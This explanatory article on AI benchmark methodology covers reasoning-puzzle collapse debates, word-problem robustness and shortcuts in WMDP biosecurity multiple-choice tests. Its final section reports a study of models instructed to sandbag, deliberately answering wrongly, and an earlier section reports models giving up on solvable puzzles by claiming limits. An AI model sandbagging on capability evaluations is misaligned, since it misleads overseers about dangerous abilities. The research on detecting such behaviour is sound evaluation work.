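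Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, instead left the language recognizable and deleted one example that the solver needs. In a puzzle about Pali, an ancient Indian language, only one example contains *hoti*, the word for "is". Two questions depend on that word, so a solver who doesn't know Pali should be unable to answer them without the example.

The researchers measured the damage from deleting an example by counting the questions that need a word found in no other example. Of 53 puzzles, 46 had at least one example whose deletion would cause damage. The researchers deleted the most damaging example from each of these puzzles and told three leading models to decline any question that the remaining examples did not give enough information to answer. The models rarely declined and often gave the correct answer.

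This suggests that the models used something other than the examples, but not necessarily memory. The method treats every distinct word as separate information, but a solver can sometimes work out a missing form from related words, so Majmudar and Filatova don't claim that the damaged questions are impossible to answer by reasoning.

### Newer olympiad results

GPT-5's 48% no longer represents what the best models can do on such puzzles. *Can GPT-5 Pro win the gold medal on International Linguistics Olympiad (IOL)?* (yongzx, 2025) found that GPT-5 Pro could not win gold on that year's problems. A year later, *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) gave models the 2026 problems before they were published, and members of the olympiad's jury graded the answers. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5 points, above the gold-medal threshold of 70 and enough for fourth place. Gemini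 3.6 Flash scored 60.5, enough for silver.

The jury also awards points for explaining the rules, so translating from memory would not have earned a high score. Sánchez and colleagues then removed the languages' names and background information and retested seven models with automatic scoring. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 3.0 points, GPT-5.6 Sol lost 5.6, and DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 7.4, but all seven models' changes were small enough to be due to chance. Averaged over the models, scores dropped clearly only on the problem about Yélî Dnye, a language of Papua New Guinea, where they fell by 5.8 points.

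These results suggest that the models needed little help from the names and descriptions. They don't show how the models would do if the languages were disguised, because the words kept their normal spelling. In a separate multiple-choice test, nine models had to pick out real words of the five languages from four options. They scored between 37.5% and 75%, compared with 25% for guessing, so the models could still recognize some information in the spelling. Respelling the 2026 problems by the LingOly-TOO method would show how much of the medal-level performance depends on the normal spelling.

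## Puzzles and mathematics problems: other reasons why accuracy changes with difficulty

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that leading AI models solved small versions of four logic puzzles but failed completely on larger ones. They concluded that the models had not learned problem-solving methods that generalize. They did not name a shortcut the models might be using, so they had no heuristic baseline or separating items. Their main evidence was a level profile that fell to zero. Critics soon offered other explanations for the fall, and later experiments have tested several of them.

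### Four puzzles with adjustable size

The study was about reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Shojaee and colleagues preferred puzzles to ordinary mathematics problems because a puzzle can grow without any change to its rules, and because models may have seen published problems in training. The size N sets the level:

| Puzzle | Task | What N counts | Fewest moves |
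|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks to another peg, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | Disks | 2^N − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap red and blue checkers on a line with one empty space, by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour | Checkers of each colour | (N + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take actors and their agents across a river in a small boat; an actor may be with another agent only if their own agent is there too | Actor-agent pairs | 11 for three pairs |
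| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern | Blocks | Roughly proportional to N |

Each model made 25 attempts at each size, and a program checked every move. The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. On the smallest puzzles, the models without reasoning did about as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and all the models scored zero on the largest. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves.

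Other findings made this look like more than an ordinary decline. The models wrote less reasoning near the size at which accuracy collapsed, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting a full solution algorithm in the prompt did not help them solve larger towers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also solved five-disk towers, which take 31 moves, almost every time, but failed river crossings with three pairs, which take only 11.

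### Answers too long to write out

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the models could work out how to solve the towers but did not write out thousands of moves. At about ten tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the limit of 64,000, but a 13-disk solution takes about 82,000. Shojaee and colleagues dropped towers of more than 12 disks from the revised version of their paper. The limit does not explain failures at eight disks, where the whole solution takes about 2,600 tokens.

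Lawsen suggested that models also stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. In one published output, a model described the pattern and added that it would stop there to keep the answer short. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first wrong move usually comes early, around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. A model that only stopped early would leave an incomplete list of correct moves.

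In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model failed on the Tower of Hanoi by giving up, claiming that the task exceeded its limits, and how often it attempted a solution and got it wrong. All the problems were small enough to fit within those limits.

| Model | Failures from giving up | Failures from a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.4% | 26.6% |
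| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.3% | 33.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 58.4% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% | 80.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 94.9% |

The two models that gave up most often are the reasoning models that Shojaee and colleagues at Apple studied most closely. The percentages may not apply to Apple's results, because the team kept only answers in the requested format, which could have excluded many refusals.

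A model that gives up on a puzzle might not have been able to solve it anyway, but at least some of the failures came from stopping rather than from a missing ability. When Igbinedion and colleagues trained a model on correct solutions that contained no mention of running out of space, it gave up less than half as often, and its accuracy improved more than when they trained it on all correct solutions.

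Asking for a few moves at a time removes the problem of length. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, starting each request from the position the previous moves had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and had trouble from four disks on. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without finishing.

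Lawsen had tried a different way to shorten the answer, asking several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Nearly all the programs were correct, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues objected that such programs are standard and probably appear in the training data. Writing one shows that a model knows a method for the puzzle, perhaps only from memory, but not that it can carry out the steps.

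### River crossings with no solution

Lawsen's most damaging objection was that some of the river crossings had no solution. With a boat for three people, nobody can get six or more pairs across. Apple had used this boat for all the larger puzzles, so every model was bound to score zero on those with six or more pairs. The revised paper includes only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. Shojaee and colleagues say their conclusion still holds, because the models mostly failed on puzzles with three or more pairs.

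Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the test with solvable puzzles only, making ten attempts at each. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, the size at which the models Apple tested had failed. It also reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The hardest puzzles had four or five pairs and a boat for three.

A simple rule explains why 100 pairs can be easier than five. A boat for four can take two pairs across, and one pair can then bring it back. No actor is ever separated from their agent, so this is safe, and repeating it gets 100 pairs across in 197 trips. The rule works for any number of pairs without a search for safe combinations, though Gemini may not have used it. A boat for three cannot hold two pairs, so the rule fails and the solver has to plan. Ranking the puzzles by the number of pairs would therefore put some of the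 easiest items at the highest level.

### Small errors over many moves

Compounding errors can also make accuracy collapse, even if the individual moves never get harder. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so it roughly squares the chance of a perfect solution. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.73% of the time, which is about one error in 370 moves. It would then solve 84% of towers with six disks, 71% with seven, 50% with eight, 25% with nine and 6% with ten.

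Shojaee and colleagues tested one version of this explanation. Models usually pick each token partly at random, so a long answer gives more chances for an unlucky pick. With this randomness switched off, DeepSeek-R1 solved no eight-disk towers, compared with 18.2% when it was on, so random picks were not the cause. This does not rule out compounding error, because a model with slightly imprecise internal calculations can make mistakes even without random picks.

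The position of the first mistake is better evidence against a constant error rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves before its first mistake with 10 disks, but fewer than 50 with 12. With a constant error rate, the first mistake would come after about the same number of moves in both cases.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that the simple compounding formula fits real results poorly. They assume instead that small errors in a model's attention build up over a text and that the output goes wrong once their total crosses a threshold. Accuracy on a task with c steps is then

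a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where r is a noise rate, q is roughly the number of plausible ways to go wrong, Γ is the gamma function and γ is the lower incomplete gamma function. For q = 2, this reduces to a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). The table compares it with the simple formula, using r = 0.0001 and making the two agree at 100 steps:

| Steps | Simple compounding | Accumulated error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 98% |
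| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 40% | 22% |
| 400 | 16% | 6% |

Under the second formula, accuracy stays near 100% on short tasks and then falls steeply as tasks get longer, a pattern that Apple's study called a collapse.

To test this on the Tower of Hanoi, Raju and Netrapalli always used ten disks and asked only for the first c moves, so the answer could get longer while the puzzle stayed the same size. They shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorized solution would not work, and gave the models a rule for each move. The rule was to write the move's number in binary and find the last 1, whose position from the right shows which disk to move. For example, moves 1 to 4 are 1, 10, 11 and 100 in binary, so they move the smallest disk, the second smallest, the smallest again and the third smallest.

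Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 still became much less accurate as the number of moves grew, and the formula fitted their results. A good fit with two adjustable numbers does not prove that errors in attention are the cause. But these models did not have to work out a method, so their failures came from carrying one out.

The formula failed completely in one case, when Gemini 2.5 Pro added ordinary numbers, but it fitted once the prompt told the model how to add. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths. If accuracy changes irregularly with difficulty, the model may therefore be changing its method between levels.

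Both sides accept that models fail even when given the algorithm. Shojaee and colleagues call this a limit on following logical steps, while Raju and Netrapalli say it is not a failure of reasoning. If the test is meant to measure whether a model can carry out hundreds of steps exactly, the failures count whatever their cause, but they count for much less if it is meant to measure whether a model can work out how to solve a puzzle. People who understand the puzzle also make slips. Even *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, a Communications of the ACM article that sided with Apple, acknowledged that many people make mistakes with eight disks.

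### A few hard moves

Errors can be concentrated in a few steps of a solution. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave models the best strategy for a puzzle and asked for each move in a separate request that contained only the current position, so that earlier mistakes and long texts could not interfere. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any move. In Checker Jumping, most moves had error rates near zero, but at the larger sizes o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few moves wrong more than half the time.

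This difference matters when a model votes on each move. In Pushkin and Abbé's version, the model keeps answering until one move has three more votes than any other. If the model is wrong 8% of the time and always makes the same mistake, the wrong move wins about 0.07% of the time. If it is wrong 60% of the time, the wrong move wins 77% of the time. Voting therefore almost eliminates occasional errors but makes consistent ones more frequent.

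As a result, accuracy rose and fell as the puzzles grew. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved Checker Jumping in 20% of runs with 13 checkers of each colour, 100% with 14, 0% with 15 and 96% with 16. Success depended on whether a puzzle contained a move that the model consistently got wrong. These moves differed between models, so they were not simply the hardest parts of the puzzle.

Pushkin and Abbé then asked for eight moves ahead whenever the votes disagreed, and combined the answers from neighbouring positions. This raised GPT-5.2's success rate to 100% for 13 to 16 checkers and 80% for 17. The model could solve puzzles on which it had scored zero once it had a chance to detect moves that led to dead ends.

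### Later models on the same puzzles

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine puzzles with up to six levels each. The models included GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V3.2, all released in 2025. All six models solved the first two levels of the Tower of Hanoi, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth. In river crossings, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro did well throughout, while the other models often failed from the second level on.

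GPT-5 Pro did best overall, with about 80% of its answers correct, but it failed the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi. DeepSeek V3.2 failed early on several puzzles but was the only model to solve the highest level of Rubik's Cube. A model's highest solved level on one puzzle is therefore a poor predictor of how far it will get on another.

An abrupt decline in accuracy cannot show that a model relies on pattern matching. Utsho and colleagues reason that accuracy should decline gradually if a model follows an algorithm and abruptly if it relies on pattern matching. They found abrupt declines and concluded that the models use brittle rules of thumb. But they also give the compounding formula and note that it predicts a sharp collapse in the Tower of Hanoi.

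### Word problems with extra clauses

A similar argument had begun a year earlier over school arithmetic. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), which shares four of its six authors with Apple's puzzle study, made templates from 100 problems in GSM8K, a well-known set of arithmetic word problems. A program changed the names and numbers in each template. The researchers also made the problems easier by removing a clause, or harder by adding one or two. Accuracy fell as they added clauses, and it often fell slightly when only the numbers changed.

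The statistical objection is that a drop of a few points between the original problems and the new versions is weak evidence that a model had memorized the originals. The original scores came from a single set of 100 problems. A model that gets 90% of such problems right in the long run could score anywhere from 84% to 96% on a set of that size by chance. Critics also pointed out that the new versions often used larger numbers, which makes the arithmetic harder.

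The largest drops came from adding an irrelevant sentence, and chance does not explain them. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and the added sentence mentions that five of them were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, although the correct calculation had not changed. The problems with and without the sentence are matched pairs that also help show whether models use every number in the text, a shortcut that works on many ordinary word problems but fails when a number is irrelevant.

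The drop in accuracy from the extra clauses is harder to interpret. The clauses add steps, so the drop could come from compounding errors. The strongest models of 2024 lost relatively little accuracy from the extra clauses but more from the irrelevant sentence, which suggests that the two changes tested different weaknesses.

### Expressions with the same number of operations

So far, the levels have depended on puzzle size or the number of steps, but two problems with the same number of steps can still differ in difficulty. In the game Countdown, the player must combine given numbers with +, −, × and ÷ to reach a target, using each number once. For example, 6 ÷ (1 − 3 ÷ 4) makes 24 from 1, 3, 4 and 6.

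Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained small Qwen 2.5 models on puzzles with three or four numbers, using reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers. They then sorted the models' answers by the shape of the expression. The table covers four-number answers whose last operation is a division, and gives the share of answers of each shape that were correct:

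| Shape | Example | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two numbers ÷ two numbers | (A + B) ÷ (C − D) | 88% | 91% |
| Three numbers ÷ one number | (A × B + C) ÷ D | 77% | 83% |
| One number ÷ three numbers | A ÷ (B − C ÷ D) | 61% | 80% |

All three shapes have three operations, so a test that sets levels by the number of operations would put them at the same level. Park and colleagues think that the last shape is hard because a model writes from left to right, so it has to write "6 ÷" before the part that makes this a good choice. The disadvantage was smaller in the larger model, and it disappeared for expressions whose last operation is a subtraction.

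Both structure and length affected the difficulty of puzzles in Park and colleagues' results. They conclude that structure determines difficulty, not length, but their results support this only for puzzles of the same length. The models found a correct answer within 32 attempts for 94 to 98% of puzzles with four numbers, 68 to 75% with five and 41 to 45% with six. The models had not trained on puzzles with five or six numbers, so unfamiliarity may explain some of this fall.

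Models that learned from worked solutions mastered the shapes in a different order from models that learned from rewards. The difficulty of a shape therefore depends partly on how a model was trained, and a difficulty scale that suits one model may not suit another.

The usual way of generating Countdown puzzles hides these differences. A program builds a random expression and keeps it if the result is a whole number from 1 to 99. It can build A + B + C + D in 120 ways but A ÷ (B − C ÷ D) in only one. About half of random additions and subtractions give a result in the allowed range, compared with about 5% of multiplications and divisions. So most of the puzzles are simple sums, and the average score mainly reflects how well a model handles those. Park and colleagues instead chose the shape of the expression first and then looked for numbers that fitted it, so that every shape appeared about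 equally often. Test makers who do the same at every level can avoid mistaking a change in the mix of shapes for an effect of difficulty.

### Difficulty estimated from models' answers

Researchers can also rank items by how models do on them. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, gives each item a difficulty β and each test-taker an ability θ. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the probability of a correct answer is

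P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

A test-taker, whether a person or a model, has a 50% chance of answering an item correctly when their ability equals its difficulty. The chance is 73% if their ability is one unit above the difficulty and 88% if it is two units above. The method finds the abilities and difficulties that best explain the right and wrong answers. When every test-taker has answered every item, it ranks the items by how many test-takers got them right.

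*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to six benchmarks, using published results from more than 4,000 language models for each. The resulting difficulty scores were mostly only weakly related to human measures of difficulty, such as school grade or the length of the answer. In GSM8K, problems with more reasoning steps tended to be harder for models, with a rank correlation of 0.49 (1 would be perfect agreement). In MATH, a set of competition problems, the correlation was −0.08. A profile based on the number of steps would therefore sort GSM8K problems roughly by difficulty for models, but not MATH problems.

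The researchers then divided each benchmark into ten levels, trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring levels and less on distant ones, where the models sometimes did worse than before training. If the levels differed only in how much of one skill they required, training on hard items should have helped more consistently with easy ones. The limited transfer suggests that the levels also differ in the kind of skill they require, although training on a narrow set of items can also damage a model's other abilities.

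Difficulty levels defined by which items models miss cannot diagnose a shortcut by themselves, because accuracy will fall from level to level whether or not the models use one. If most models in the sample always pick option C in a multiple-choice test, items with C as the right answer will rank as easy and all the others as hard. Any model that always picks C will then do well at the easy levels and badly at the hard ones, though the levels reflect only the position of the right answer. If the models in the sample read the questions instead, the items that rank as hard may require more knowledge or reasoning.

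Kordi and colleagues checked their ranking on Qwen3 models, which were not in the original sample, and accuracy again fell as estimated difficulty rose. This shows that newer models tend to miss the same items, but not why they miss them. The ranking can still help find suspicious items. If people find an item hard but nearly all models get it right, evaluators could check whether a shortcut gives the answer or whether the item was in the training data.

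### Problems that are hard for people

Human ratings avoid the circularity, but they may not predict what models find hard. *How Hard is Math?* (Helzerman, Wilson and McLeman, 2026) compared expert difficulty ratings with the scores of contestants and language models on 360 problems from the Putnam Competition, a mathematics contest for university students in North America. All the problems were rated 7 to 9 on a ten-point scale. The contestants' scores followed the ratings closely, with a correlation of 0.80, and fell as the problems got harder, but the average accuracy of six language models stayed about the same at all three levels.

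On two benchmarks with a wider range of levels, some measures of the models' solutions did follow the ratings moderately well. The difference may be partly because a pattern is harder to see across only three neighbouring levels, although the same three levels were enough to separate the human contestants' results.

The study shows that similar accuracy at every difficulty level does not necessarily indicate a robust skill. Here, this pattern appeared in models for which the problems' order of difficulty differed from the order for people. The study does not show that difficulty ratings are useless for current models, because it tested small or older ones, such as GPT-4o-mini and the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. An AI grader that agrees with human graders 86% of the time marked the answers, and its mistakes could have obscured small differences between levels.

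### Rival causes of a falling profile

An evaluator can check for each of these causes before treating a fall in accuracy as a sign of a shortcut. Several can affect accuracy in the same test.

| Possible cause | How to rule it out |
|---|---|
| A shortcut that works mainly at easy levels | Compare separating items with the other items at the same level. Equal accuracy on equally difficult items rules out the named shortcut. |
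| Errors that build up over many steps | Start every step from a correct position. If accuracy per step still falls at higher levels, accumulated errors are not the whole cause. |
| Harder individual steps | Measure the error rate of each step from a correct position. Equal rates at every level rule this out. |
| Answers too long for the output limit | Calculate how many tokens a full answer needs, and check that it fits at every level. |
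| Giving up early | Score complete attempts separately. If their accuracy falls just as much, giving up does not explain the profile. |
| Items with no solution or a wrong answer key | Solve every item with a reliable program before testing any model. |
| Fewer similar examples in the training data | Change the labels or spelling at every level. If the profile keeps its shape, familiarity with the originals does not explain it. |
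| A different mix of items at each level | Use the same proportions of structures and answer positions at every level. |
| Levels defined by models' mistakes | Set the levels by structure, before looking at any model's answers. |
| Chance | Test enough items at each level to make the margin of error much smaller than the fall. |

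## Multiple-choice safety tests: answers given without using the question

Developers use multiple-choice tests to estimate how much a model knows about dangerous subjects. One of the best known is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, which Scale Labs describes as 3,668 questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Its makers removed sensitive information before publishing it, so it tests related knowledge rather than dangerous instructions. Researchers also use it to check whether a method for removing such knowledge from a model has worked. In that case they want a low score, but a shortcut can keep the score high even when the knowledge is gone.

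Multiple-choice safety questions don't have a number of steps or nested clauses that could define difficulty levels. Evaluators can instead show a model only the answer options to find out which questions it can answer using a shortcut.

### Biology questions that models answered from the options

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, asked whether a model stays ignorant of a subject that its training data leave out. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on unfiltered text and others on text without documents about biology that could be misused. They then tested the models on the 1,273 four-option biology questions in WMDP. But they found that always choosing the longest option scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

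Models seem to favour long options. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) found this preference in vision-language models of various sizes and on several data sets. One experiment used 200 items on which the correct option was the shorter one, so always choosing the longest option would give the wrong answer on every item. Inside a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the preference for the long wrong option appeared at layer 14, and the answer typically stopped changing by layer 24.

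To find the affected biology questions, O'Brien and colleagues gave three other models only the answer options. Llama 3.3 70B chose the right one 54.7% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. Llama 3.3 probably had not memorized the answers, because its training data reportedly end before WMDP came out. The researchers removed the 405 questions (32%) that all three models got right and called the remaining 868 the robust subset.

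This procedure splits the questions by whether a shortcut works, not by structural complexity. A question that models can answer from its options alone may be as long and demanding as one they can't. The 868 robust questions are not all separating items, because one or two of the three models answered some of them correctly. The published totals imply that, given only the options, Llama 3.3 answered about 34% of the robust questions correctly, Llama 4 Scout 29% and OLMo 2 27%. The options therefore still contain some clues that Llama 3.3 can use.

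### What the robust subset changed

O'Brien and colleagues then scored their own models on each group, this time with the questions visible. The strong filter removed every training document containing at least two terms from a list. In the last phase of training, the weak filter let some of these documents back in after a second check.

| Training data | All 1,273 questions | 405 answerable from options | 868 robust questions |
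|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

The main conclusion, that filtering removes knowledge, holds on the robust subset. Filtering removed 42 to 46% of the unfiltered model's margin above chance on the full test and 47 to 51% on the robust subset. But the filtered models seemed to retain less knowledge when tested on the robust subset, where they scored only 9 or 10 points above chance, compared with about 15 on the full test. Llama 3.3 scored about as well on the robust subset without being shown the questions.

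A second version of the test, in which the model never sees the options together, removed most of the remaining lead. The researchers calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer given the question, corrected for the answer's length and took the most probable one as the model's choice. They left out 197 questions that make sense only with all the options in view. The unfiltered model scored 36.3%, the strongly filtered one 24.4% and the weakly filtered one 26.8%, so the filtered models were at chance. This format is also harder in general, so a little knowledge could have gone undetected.

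The format affected other conclusions too. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which scrambles a trained model's internal processing of a subject. Circuit breaking looked slightly better on the multiple-choice questions, and filtering did when the options were hidden. An attack that altered the models' activations raised the filtered models' scores on multiple choice but not when the options were hidden, perhaps because the attack had taught them general tricks for choosing among options. Training on documents with deliberately false biology often raised the filtered models' scores, although such documents should not teach correct facts.

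Filtering could also have lowered scores by removing examples of multiple-choice questions from the training data. To check this, the researchers trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on almost 99,000 such questions from other subjects. Both gained about two points on the robust subset, so the gap between them remained.

The paper's term "shortcut questions" may be inaccurate for the 405 removed questions. Filtering lowered scores on them by 17 to 24 points, compared with about 9 on the robust questions. Rules such as always choosing the longest option require no biology, so filtering would not have lowered the score of a model that relied on them. The unfiltered model must have used knowledge on many of these questions, for example to reject options that are false regardless of the question. The subtraction from the first section would therefore put its use of shortcuts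 too high, at 30% (73.3 − 43.2), because the two groups of questions are not equally hard for a model that knows the subject.

### High scores and harder versions

Developers still report results on the full test. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores of 78.1 to 86.4% on all 1,273 biology questions for four models, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses all 408 chemistry questions. Answering from the options alone can't explain scores in the eighties. A model that scores 86.4% answered about 1,100 questions correctly, so even if it got all 405 removed questions right, it must also have got 80% of the robust ones right. The shortcut matters much more for scores of 40 or 50%, the range where weak models and models with filtered knowledge score.

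A high score still doesn't show that a model could help someone build a weapon. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* describes WMDP as a test of textbook-like knowledge and calls a test of practical laboratory knowledge much more informative.

Ivanov and Volkov (2025), in *Resurrecting saturated LLM benchmarks with adversarial encoding*, made the biology questions harder by presenting them in pairs or adding options, and stronger models' scores fell. Pairing creates a second difficulty level, but it would not expose the longest-option rule. If a pair counts only when both answers are right, a model that knows 86% of single answers would get about 74% of the pairs. The longest-option rule would drop from 46% to 21%, but so would a model that really knows 46% of the answers, so their scores would be identical at both levels.

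### How much the options give away

The same weakness affects many general tests. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer without ever showing it the question. They then tested it on new items:

| Test | Guessing | Options only |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (college subjects) | 25% | 39% |
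| MMLU-Pro (harder version with ten options) | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate subjects) | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% |

Language models wrote many of the wrong options in MMLU-Pro, which may have made those options easier to tell from the right ones. Earlier repairs did not always help. TruthfulQA cut the number of options to two because models could find the odd one out among four. When models are prompted with only the options, they do worse on GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up part of the older test HellaSwag, than on HellaSwag itself. After training, however, the options-only score was 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

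The robust WMDP subset has the same limitation because O'Brien and colleagues only prompted their three models and did not train them to use the options. Newer models may also find clues that older ones missed, as the title of a 2026 study of legal tests, *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, suggests. However, a trained classifier shows only that the options contain a pattern, which a language model that can read the question may not use.

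### Working out the missing question

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the answer options, without the questions. All 12 did well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions with mostly four options. Step-by-step reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 15 of 36 combinations of model and test, compared with 25 when the models also saw the question.

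The written reasoning showed some superficial rules, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. One ARC question asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, which gives off heat, and offers a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, also a correct answer, the model chose the glass bottle. The two versions form a matched pair that tests for the odd-one-out rule.

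More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to guess the question. On ARC, when a model guessed the question, its guess had the same meaning as the real one 83% of the time if it chose the right answer and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one. Balepur and colleagues therefore argue that success without the question is not always a flaw in the test. They treat the models' written reasoning as soft evidence, since it may not show what determined the answers.

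*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) counts a question as having a shortcut only if a majority of three strong models answer it from the options alone and the question they guess from those options doesn't match the real one. On TruthfulQA, 83% of questions could be answered from the options, but only 6% counted as having shortcuts after matching guesses were excluded. The share with shortcuts was 12% on MMLU and MMLU-Pro. Removing the questions with shortcuts did not change the ranking of ten models.

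The TruthfulQA figure, though low, may still overstate how often models work out the question. The same study found 47% of TruthfulQA's questions online, so a model could have remembered a question instead. A language model also judged whether two questions matched, and it agreed with human annotators 82% of the time.

A model that can work out a biology question from its four answer choices alone probably knows the subject, but the robust subset excludes such questions along with those where the answer's length gives it away. The robust score is better for checking whether filtering has left any hazardous knowledge in the model. Developers who look only at that score before release could underestimate how much the model knows.

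Removing the options avoids the problem. Chandak and colleagues let a model answer freely and have a second model compare its answer with a reference answer. On hard mathematics problems, even a second model with 1.7 billion parameters agreed almost perfectly with exact grading (0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Multiple-choice results reached only 0.26, mostly because models chose the right option for problems they could not solve without the options.

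*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found a similar gap for questions about the news. On average, Gemini 3 Pro scored 11 points higher on multiple-choice than on free-response questions, and GPT-4o mini scored 21 points higher. Only part of such a gap comes from shortcuts, because recognizing an answer is easier than recalling it.

### Models told to underperform

Clues in the options make a model look more knowledgeable than it is, but a model can also hide what it knows by deliberately giving wrong answers. Researchers call this sandbagging, and it would be a serious problem in a test of dangerous abilities. Cacioli (2026), in *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation*, studied how two small Meta models, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, sandbag when told to. Each model answered 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions with options A to J,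 first honestly and then once under each of six instructions to do badly.

Cacioli's first measure is the entropy of the answer positions, which is high when the answers are spread evenly over the ten letters. If p_i is the share of answers at position i, the entropy is

E = −(p_A log p_A + … + p_J log p_J) / log 10

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. The entropy is 1 if it picks each of the ten letters ten times, and 0 if it picks E every time. If it picks E and F 50 times each, the entropy is log 2 / log 10 = 0.30.

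The second measure is the correlation between a question's difficulty and whether the model answers it correctly under the instruction. The model gives only one honest answer per question, so a question counts as easy if that answer was right and hard if it was wrong. Cacioli takes a clearly negative correlation as a sign that the model is still using the content, and a correlation near zero as a sign that it isn't.

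For example, take five easy questions and five hard ones. If a model told to underperform gets three of the easy ones and one of the hard ones right, the correlation is

−(3 × 4 − 2 × 1) / √(5 × 5 × 4 × 6) = −0.41

If it gets two of each right, the correlation is zero.

These are the results, with Llama 3 8B first and Llama 3.1 8B second in each cell:

| Instruction | Accuracy | Entropy | Correlation |
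|---|---|---|---|
| Answer honestly | 38% / 41% | 0.97 / 0.98 | |
| Vague request to do badly | 30% / 33% | 0.92 / 0.92 | −0.57 / −0.58 |
| Explicit request to underperform | 22% / 22% | 0.70 / 0.60 | −0.37 / −0.36 |
| Imitate a weaker model | 14% / 19% | 0.53 / 0.50 | −0.18 / −0.29 |
| Give wrong answers | 14% / 18% | 0.86 / 0.84 | −0.12 / −0.27 |
| Choose the least likely option | 17% / 18% | 0.80 / 0.62 | −0.17 / −0.22 |
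| Two-step avoidance of the right answer | 10% / 13% | 0.01 / 0.20 | +0.07 / −0.01 |

The two-step instruction had the most extreme effect. Llama 3 answered 99.9% of the questions with the letter I, and Llama 3.1 answered 87.4% with it. Both models always answered I when they were shown the answer format without a question. They had apparently defaulted to one letter, so their accuracy was close to the 10% that answering every question with the same letter would give. Cacioli can't tell whether the two steps caused this, because no other instruction had two steps.

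### A position habit together with real knowledge

When explicitly asked to underperform, Llama 3 answered E about half the time, but it still used the content of the questions. Its accuracy and the correlation imply that it got about 41% of the easy questions and about 10% of the hard ones right. A model that ignored the content should have scored about 10% on both.

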